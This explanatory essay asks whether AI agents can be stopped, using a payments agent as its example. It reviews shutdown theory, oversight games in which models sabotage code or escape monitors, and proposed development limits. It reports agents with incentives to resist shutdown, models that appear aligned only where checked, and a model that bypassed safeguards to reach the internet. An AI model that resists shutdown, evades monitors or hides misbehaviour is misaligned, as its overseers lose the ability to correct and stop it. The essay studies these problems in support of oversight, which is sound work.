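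None of these accounts gives a failure-to-yield rate, because none reports how often agents ignored a valid order to stop. The company with the payments agent can collect better data about its own system. For every fault, including those a clerk catches in time, it can log when the first wrong payment left, when an alert appeared, when somebody decided to act, when the last payment left and when the accounts were correct again. The bank's records show both payment times even if nobody was watching. If the company also logs every stop order and whether the agent obeyed it, it will know how many attempts to stop the agent worked, which is information no public database provides.

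## Whether control can last as systems grow more capable

Suppose the payments agent passes every test so far, and its developer then offers a stronger model. How much of the evidence carries over depends on why the old agent stopped. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. People can shut it down whenever they like, because it has no information about being shut down and no way to prevent it. That tells us nothing about a successor that has both. Once an agent can interfere with its off-switch, whether it shuts down also depends on what it wants. ("Want" and "believe" are shorthand here for how an agent acts, which is also how Thornley uses them.)

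The company can sort its old results accordingly. Revoking the credential worked because the bank rejects revoked credentials, and it will reject the new agent's too, unless the new agent finds another route to the money. The old agent's obedience to typed orders is evidence only about the old weights. The weakest evidence comes from trials in which the old agent looked for a way around the stop and failed, because the new model may be skilled enough to find one. The company can repeat its tests on each new model, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) makes this easier by building shutdown tests from recorded agent runs. It can't test models that nobody has built yet, so predictions about those have to rely on trends and theory.

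### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and requires complete certainty of both control and safety. He concludes that none of his four types of control meets this standard. Under explicit control, the system follows orders literally, but it would violate the order "Disobey!" whether it obeyed or not. Under delegated control, the system decides everything, and he argues that a superintelligence whose values differ from ours would have to impose them on us or replace us with people who share them. The two intermediate types trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither. He also cites limits from other fields, such as the law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs a range of responses to match the disturbances it faces.

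The paradox shows that no system can obey every possible order. But "stop paying" is an order about payments, not obedience, so it creates no paradox, and the company doesn't need the orders that do. The law of requisite variety is also less of an obstacle to stopping a system than to steering it. Revoking a credential makes every attempted payment fail, so one response is enough.

Yampolskiy's demand for certainty is harder to answer. He holds that partial safety is worthless where human survival is at stake, and no number of clean test runs can provide certainty. The demand is excessive for an agent that pays invoices. He accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that only plays noughts and crosses. The forecasts he collects, none of which rests on a proof, range from a 1% chance of aligning a fully automated system within 20 years to a 90% chance of aligning advanced AI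 with its operators' goals in a narrow sense.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, do offer a proof. It relies on the halting problem: no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a checker can always tell whether program R, given input D, will harm people.
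2. Take any program T with input I. Build a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T halts, so the checker's answer reveals whether T halts.
4. No program can reveal that for every T and I, so the checker cannot exist.

A controller that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one would need such a checker, so it cannot exist either. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input.

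The theorem applies to a checker that handles every program, never makes a mistake and always gives an answer. Real controls don't need all three properties. A checker might sometimes return "unknown", and the company could block every program it doesn't clear. This would block all harmful programs, but also some harmless ones. A time limit also helps, because running a program for an hour shows whether it halts within an hour.

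Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard tiny programs can be to analyse with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting. In 2016, about 40 programs with only five internal states had still not been successfully analysed. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case and proved that the best known program, found in 1989, writes the most symbols. The general problem is undecidable, but this case could still be solved.

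They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that similar restrictions would stop a superintelligence from helping with problems such as epidemics and poverty. The restriction can instead apply to the software around a model. The company could write a short program that rejects any payment above €500 or to an account outside an approved list. Engineers could prove that it does so for every possible request, without analysing the model that makes the requests.

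Such a proof shows that the system follows the rule, not that it does no harm. The rule would still allow a €400 payment to an approved supplier who turns out to be a fraudster. The more tasks people give a system, the more harm it can do through actions that any simple rule has to allow. This limits verification in practice more than the halting problem does.

### The off-switch game

If fixed rules can't catch everything, it matters whether a capable agent would let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model in which an agent wants what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide.

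Suppose the payments agent could pay a new supplier early in return for a discount. The agent estimates a 0.6 probability that the offer is genuine, which would be worth +10 to the company, and a 0.4 probability that it is fraudulent, which would be worth −15.

Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0

Defer to a perfect overseer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better by 6 because the overseer blocks the payment if it is bad and allows it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

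Now suppose the agent is more confident, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the overseer decides wrongly 10% of the time.

Act at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 15 = 8.75

Defer: 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 15 = 8.475

The incentive to defer has gone. Let p be the agent's probability that the action is good, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. As long as acting looks at least as good as switching off, deferring pays only if the overseer's error rate is below

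(1 − p)L / ( (1 − p)L + pG )

| Agent's probability that the action is good | Overseer error rate below which deferring pays |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% |

The limit is zero when the agent is completely certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that an agent certain of an action's value gains by deferring only if the person is rational. A more capable agent will presumably be more confident in its judgements, often with good reason, so the overseer has to become more accurate just to keep the agent's incentive to defer.

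In this model, if the agent's 95% estimate is correct, the company is better off on average when the agent ignores the overseer and acts. But if the agent is overconfident and the true probability is 0.6, acting is worth 0, while deferring to the same imperfect overseer is worth 4.8. The company may be unable to tell which case it is in before the payment goes out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general result for an agent whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

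incentive to defer = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the overseer's chance of approving rises with the action's value, E is the average over the agent's belief, and Pr(C) is the chance that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. Uncertainty adds to the incentive only if the overseer's decisions track what is actually good. Designers can't just make the agent very unsure of everything, because it would be of little use, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

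The game has one round, and the person is the agent's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary but may not be enough for the agent to leave its switch alone. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where each side can have private information, giving either side more information can make the agent defer more or less.

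Overseers may not know their own error rate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They tested the code and looked at its output, but they did not run the checks that would have revealed a hidden fault. The payments company should therefore plant faulty payments and count how many its staff catch, rather than ask them how sure they are.

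### Learning from interruptions

The off-switch game concerns an agent's decision about one action, but a learning agent can also come to avoid interruptions because they have reduced its reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which is an unintended effect of the interruptions.

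They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it ends up learning, so that it goes on to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own choice of action, and not as an event in its environment. Whether this works depends on how the agent updates its estimates. Two standard methods do it as follows:

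Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

If a person forces a robot to stand still, Sarsa lowers the value it assigns to the situation that led to the poor result, so the robot learns to avoid that situation. Q-learning updates its values using the best action available, so the interruption has no lasting effect on what the robot learns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also prove that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, can be safely interruptible. This is a counterexample to the claim that sufficient intelligence alone leads an agent to resist interruption.

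The guarantee for Q-learning has conditions that the payments company can't meet. The agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, but once a payment can't be recalled, the agent has no way back to the situation before it. The stop must also fail sometimes early on so that the agent can explore, which may be tolerable in a simulator but not with real money. Under one proposed schedule, the stop would work 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000.

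*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's choices directly, are not safely interruptible, though a modification sometimes makes them so. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models, so the finding that Q-learning is safely interruptible gives little assurance about those models.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks what preferences would lead a capable agent to leave its shutdown button alone. The agent can do nothing, try to prevent people from pressing the button, or try to get them to press it. Suppose that staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4:

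| Choice | Chance that the button is pressed | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 7.0 |
| Try to prevent pressing | 10% | 9.4 |
| Try to cause pressing | 90% | 4.6 |

An agent that values staying on more than shutting down tries to prevent shutdown. If staying on were worth 4 to it and shutting down 10, it would try to cause shutdown. By the First Theorem, this holds in general under conditions that look innocuous, such as that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available. So an agent that satisfies the conditions leaves the shutdown button alone only if it has no preference between staying on and shutting down.

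Such indifference is hard to combine with usefulness because, according to the Second Theorem, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome or the other. Under the Third Theorem, patient agents will make sacrifices now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step for as long as it runs, and can cut the risk of an imminent shutdown by 40 percentage points. It would give up as much as 0.4 units now to do so if it values each step at half the one before, and as much as 39.6 units if it values each step at 99% of the one before. Long tasks require patience, so developers have a commercial reason to build patient agents.

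Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to solutions, because an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. He proposes an agent with preferences only between histories of the same length. It would rather pay 40 invoices than 30 in an hour, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for five. It therefore has no reason to prevent or hasten a shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for such gaps in an agent's preferences.

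Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents of this type in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button to extend the game. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality between lengths as

neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1 on neutrality, and one that picks the longer 90% of the time scores 0.47. The trained agents came close to the best possible score. They also collected nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they picked.

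Thorstad objects to that last qualification. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent extends it to five. Ordinary agents tend to extend it and collect both coins, while a neutral agent extends it only about half the time, even if the extension would bring a thousand coins. He calls this a safety tax. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their measure and ordinary usefulness. The tax is probably small for an agent that pays invoices during fixed hours, but it would be large for one that had to keep a service running.

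### Replies to the theorems

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest. An agent may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked, just as his dog would like to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it on command. Thornley's setting doesn't include such a request, which would give the agent a reason to think that continuing is dangerous. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also distinguish between tampering with the button unprompted and tampering with it after a request. This would violate Thornley's condition that only the results of tampering matter.

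The off-switch game shows when the first part of this reply works. When the agent is 95% sure the payment is good and the overseer is wrong 10% of the time, a stop order raises the agent's probability that the payment is bad from 5% to 32%. Going ahead is still worth about +2, so an agent that weighed only consequences would ignore the order. It would obey if the possible loss were above 21 instead of 15. Thorstad confines his argument to existential catastrophes, where the possible loss is enormous and the reply is strong as long as the agent cares about that loss. The reply is much weaker for ordinary failures, such as paying the wrong supplier.

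He makes a similar objection to the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's preferences, and these may outweigh the benefits of staying switched on. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals. He regards the shutdown experiments described earlier as too limited to settle the matter, since none involved serious harm.

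Thorstad also disputes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár (2023), which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation, every goal that favours shutdown then has an equally likely counterpart that favours some state in which the agent keeps running. With enough such states, the probability that the agent's goal favours shutdown becomes as small as one likes. Thorstad replies that training does constrain behaviour in new situations, because models learn general features. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. I think he is right about the assumption. But learned behaviour can also generalise badly, as it did in the model that dropped its shipping charter after 164 contrary examples, so we still need to measure how well obedience carries over to new situations.

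### Oversight across a capability gap

So far the overseer's error rate has been a given. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight succeeds or fails when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In this rating system, borrowed from chess, the overseer's chance of winning is

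p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The slope of the relation shows how much a generally stronger model gains in each role. The last column below gives the estimated success of oversight when the system's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's, using the best number of intermediate overseers.

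| Game | The overseer's task | What happens as models get stronger | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a hidden killer | Detection improves faster than deception | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots sabotage in a program | Saboteurs improve faster than auditors | 10.0% |
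| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a role-play | Monitors improve, escapers hardly | 9.4% |

Debate has the best result only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The other results depend on each game's rules as well as the gap in ability between the two sides. In Wargames, the monitors gain more from general ability than their opponents do but still do worst, so the rules must strongly favour escape. In Backdoor Code, the stronger saboteurs wrote more working backdoors but did not hide them any better. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often real oversight would fail. The slopes, which measure how much each side gains from general ability, are more informative, and they differ from game to game.

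The intermediate overseers form a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to hold, so the success rates multiply. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, both roles gain one point for each point of general ability, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal ability:

| Links in the chain | Success of each link | Success of the whole chain |
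|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Adding links helps at first because each gap is smaller, but eventually hurts because there are more chances to fail. The calculation treats the links as independent, but a flaw that one model passes on to the next would break several links at once. Engels and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with using simple games and prompting models to deceive rather than training them to.

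They also suggest a measure of how long control would last. If oversight fails with probability q each time a new system arrives, and any failure is permanent, then the number of arrivals after which the chance of still having control falls to one half is

log(1/2) / log(1 − q)

With a new system every three months, a 1% failure rate gives about 17 years, and a 10% rate about 20 months. Releasing systems half as often would double both figures. (The next section covers proposals to limit the gap itself.)

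Two other papers cite similar findings. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a 2024 study found that weak models could judge stronger ones in some settings but failed when the capability gap became too large. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites work in which strong models appeared aligned on whatever their weak supervisors could check but misbehaved elsewhere, and this happened more as the gap grew.

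Oversight also depends on what overseers can see of a system. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. This matters for companies that rely on reading a model's written reasoning, as OpenAI hopes to do in its cyber tests. A monitor that worked on one model needs to be tested again on the next, although a decrease in one model doesn't establish a trend.

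### Whether oversight can keep pace

The case for optimism is that overseers can use AI too. If last year's model is trustworthy, it can help oversee this year's, and the capability gap between them may stay the same however capable both become. Engels and colleagues' slopes give this some support. In three of their four games, general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent, so a fixed gap would become easier to manage as both sides improved. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, it helped the opponent more. AI can also contribute to safety research, as Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did by devising training methods for ten kinds of misbehaviour.

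Better oversight may not require a more capable monitor. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task where a 20-line program achieved the best possible score. The models scored near chance, on average 39.1 points below the program, and more capable models were not detectably better. With only nine models, however, the test could have missed a small or moderate difference. When told exactly what to compare, the same models got the comparison right almost every time, although an unexplained shortfall of 16.2 points remained. For the payments company, telling a monitor to compare each account number with the supplier record may help more than buying a more capable monitor.

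But a capable overseer is useful only if somebody acts on what it finds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight a company actually achieves, which may be lower because of cost or negligence. It concludes that automating AI research could either widen or narrow the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. In June, OpenAI left oversight capacity unused when it decided to let its cyber test continue after an alert.

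*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models the race with equations. In one example, people divert an ever larger share of AI labour to oversight, just enough to prevent an explosion in capability A, which then grows exponentially. Oversight capability S follows

dS/dt = θA / S

where θ is the share of labour that goes to oversight. Dividing by S means that progress gets harder as oversight improves. Although θ approaches 100%, S grows only about as fast as the square root of A. If both start at 1, then by the time capability reaches 10,000, oversight has reached about 140. Without the division by S, it would grow in proportion to capability. The outcome thus depends on how quickly oversight research gets harder, which the paper recommends measuring alongside the budget. It also cautions that treating S/A as a measure of adequate oversight is an assumption.

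The payments company can collect a small part of this evidence itself. Whenever the developer offers a new model, the company can have the model make 200 deliberately faulty payments on the test bank and hide them as well as it can. The company then counts how many the staff and their monitors catch. If they catch 190 of the old model's faulty payments but only 150 of the new model's, with the same tools and time, the company needs better checks before it switches.

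## Using these measures to limit development

The payments company can reject a new model that its staff cannot monitor, but it cannot stop the developer from training that model, using it to build the next one or selling it to somebody else. In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed limits on such steps. A limit usually needs one measurement to trigger it and another to lift it, and the two can measure different things.

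### Three kinds of limit

Limits on development take three forms, and the company could limit its own agent in the same ways. It could permanently cap each payment at €500. It could start at €500, raise the cap to €5,000 once the agent passes its stop drills, and require harder drills before the next increase. Or it could let the agent pay any sum, as long as staff can stop it and recall the money in time.

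| | Fixed ceiling on capability | Ceiling that rises as control improves | Control requirement with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators measure | Capability | Capability, then control | Control |
| What developers may not do meanwhile | Train anything above the ceiling | Train or use anything above the current ceiling | Use or release a system that has not passed |
| Who has to verify it | Inspectors who can see training runs | The same inspectors, and evaluators who can judge the evidence of control | Evaluators with access to the finished system |
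| What lifts the limit | Nothing short of a new law | A stated improvement in control, after which the next ceiling applies | Passing the test |

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning systems that exceed human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Nobody would have to judge evidence of control under such a law, but it would also ban systems that people had learned to control. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban self-improving AI only until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

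The Superintelligence Statement, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The letter is only a sentence or two long and does not define controllability. A regulator would have to decide what share of stop orders must work, how fast they must work, and whose agreement counts toward the consensus.

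Developers also can't use a control requirement to decide whether to start training a model, because testers can measure a failure-to-yield rate only once the model exists. A capability ceiling can stop a training run partway, if someone can measure capability during the run. This is the best argument for basing a limit on capability even when the real worry is control.

### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

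On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

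loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is also called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Suppose a model reads the text "Payment due in thirty days", with one token per word, and gives the four words after "Payment" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. Its loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 + 0.11) / 4 = 0.83. Its perplexity is 2.3, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely words. Most of the loss comes from "thirty", which is hard to guess. If the model gave "thirty" a probability of 0.2 instead, its loss would be 0.66 and its perplexity 1.9.

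Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models on internal company code that they had not trained on. The perplexities below are based on the assumption that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
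| The model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New capabilities that he cannot name |

He argues that perplexity stays informative after ordinary benchmarks stop being useful. Most modern tests would make little sense for GPT-2, and GPT-4 largely saturated the tests of GPT-2's day. He also expects AI to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He thinks this could produce a rapid series of advances as early as 2027, like the one OpenAI saw in mathematics, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably would not keep up.

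Developers would therefore commit not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down. He would then set further limits in the same way. As PYMNTS notes, he gave no value or date for the first limit.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Progress past each threshold would require evidence of sufficient safeguards. For the first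 threshold, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on monitorability, which they say has become harder to maintain as models have improved.

Their premise fits the distinction between alignment and controllability. But setting a limit "relative to people" requires measuring people, and neither essay gives a human perplexity score. Business Standard likewise observes that there is no agreed measure of how far an AI system may exceed human ability before restrictions apply.

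### What a perplexity limit would miss

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores in OpenAI's own graph. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, the limit would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including its reasoning models.

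Pachocki's answer is to use perplexity alongside other measurements. That is sensible, but he does not name the other measurements, which would have to detect most of what perplexity misses.

Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 170. If the first divides the text into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their losses per token are 0.68 and 0.85.

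| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 170 / 250 = 0.68 | 170 / 200 = 0.85 |
| Bits per byte | 0.245 | 0.245 |

A limit of 0.70 on log-perplexity would stop the first model but not the second. Bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by ln 2 and by the number of bytes, removes the difference. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this measure in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. He also showed that laboratories can compare models when they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data, split into tokens the same way, and got 0.819. That comparison relied on private data from OpenAI, however, and Diario TI cites the objection that outsiders cannot verify scores on a company's internal code.

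Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some of the text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 is 23% of the possible improvement if this floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor. If so, equal reductions in loss would not mean equal increases in risk.

The point on the scale at which a model would become dangerous is just as uncertain. Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is his extrapolation from recent progress, and a model could become dangerous before reaching it. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although there is little test data.

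Several of these critics still want more companies to publish their scores. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural quantity to track and build limits around. One of her colleagues, speaking personally, considered it a much better measure than computing power, because developers now get a good deal of their progress from using computing power more efficiently. The difficulty of comparing scores between companies mostly disappears when perplexity is used to track the pace of development within one company.

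Perplexity does not measure controllability. OpenAI's scores are for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, including orders to stop. Two companies that run the same model with different permissions would also get the same perplexity, but could get very different results in a stop test. At most, a low score is a warning that people will need better control.

OpenAI's plan addresses this by using capability to set the limit and monitorability to lift it. But monitoring is only part of control, as OpenAI showed when it let its cyber test continue after the June alert. If developers lifted a limit because monitoring had improved, they might still be unable to stop the next model in time, so the milestone should include a stop test.

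### Amodei's legislative proposals

Anthropic's chief executive wants the limits in law. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay, rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes five principles for legislation instead:

- Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
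- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or third parties they license, test the models, and the government can block training and internal use as well as release.
- Embedded evaluators: outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
- A speed limit: developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
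- Pacing the frontier: an agency blocks models that reach capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

The first three are control requirements, and the fifth is a rising ceiling. Parekh (2026) observes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the second and fifth together come close to a licence to train. He also contrasts Amodei's agency with OpenAI's plan, which gives governments no role and has no means of enforcement.

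Amodei's position has changed since earlier in the year, when he compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they fly. Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, likewise asked developers for testing, outside evaluation and disclosure. The November principles add a limit on capability that depends on safety, whereas aviation regulators don't limit how capable an aircraft may be.

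Wherever such a law draws the line, it has to define the harm it covers. A bill proposed by Anthropic would apply only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Almost nothing a payments agent did would reach that threshold, so the company would still need its own rules.

Amodei previously considered limiting the computing power that companies devote to capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because, in Parekh's summary, they reward companies for making models safer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. He supports letting the government block models, but expects unavoidable disputes about when it should do so because risk assessment is so immature. Inspectors would need less judgement to count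 processors than to decide whether safety has improved enough. But a fixed amount of computing power produces more capability every year, so the limit would loosen unless somebody kept lowering it.

Unlike the other limits, the waiting period expires on its own. A model that ignored half its stop orders could start work on its successor after 60 days, unless the testing rules blocked it or the agency extended the wait. The wait would also slow development less than it might appear to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures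 Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses how uncertain his figures are.

### Company pauses and frameworks

Companies have already imposed limits on themselves. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after a model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Altman and Brockman say the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that they could not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

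Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days because other research continues, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

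No outside party verifies these limits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author still believes that the company delayed something, because it disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day wait also exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Embedded evaluators might eventually be able to check both the dates and the exemptions.

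A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge was a control requirement, but a pause now depends partly on the company's lead, which has nothing to do with whether anyone can stop its models. The November delay shows that the company is still willing to slow down, but the company itself decided when to do so and for how long.

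The table compares these proposals and commitments.

| Limit | What triggers it | What developers may not do meanwhile | Who verifies | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | Superintelligence, with no stated measure | Develop it | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support |
| OpenAI's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Cross the limit | Not stated | A concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring |
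| Amodei's thresholds | Capability thresholds | Train or deploy the model | A government agency | Corresponding gains in safety and security |
| Amodei's speed limit | A significantly more capable model | Use it to improve later models | A government agency | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides |
| Anthropic's own wait | A model that advances the frontier | Use it to improve later models | Anthropic | 14 days |

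### Stopping requirements in law

Existing law does much less than any of these proposals. Perez surveyed 40 instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may start again.

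The best-known provision, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The reference to a safe state is valuable because an abrupt stop can leave a payment half recorded. But the provision sets no deadline or success rate, so a button that took an hour to work would arguably satisfy its wording. It also applies only to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and paying suppliers probably isn't one of them.

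Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown of intelligent information services. In the United States, Congress has not enacted a general regime for stopping AI systems. An executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise mandatory approval of new models. In July, a member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. State laws mostly require reports, assessments or disclosure. For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's legislature also passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

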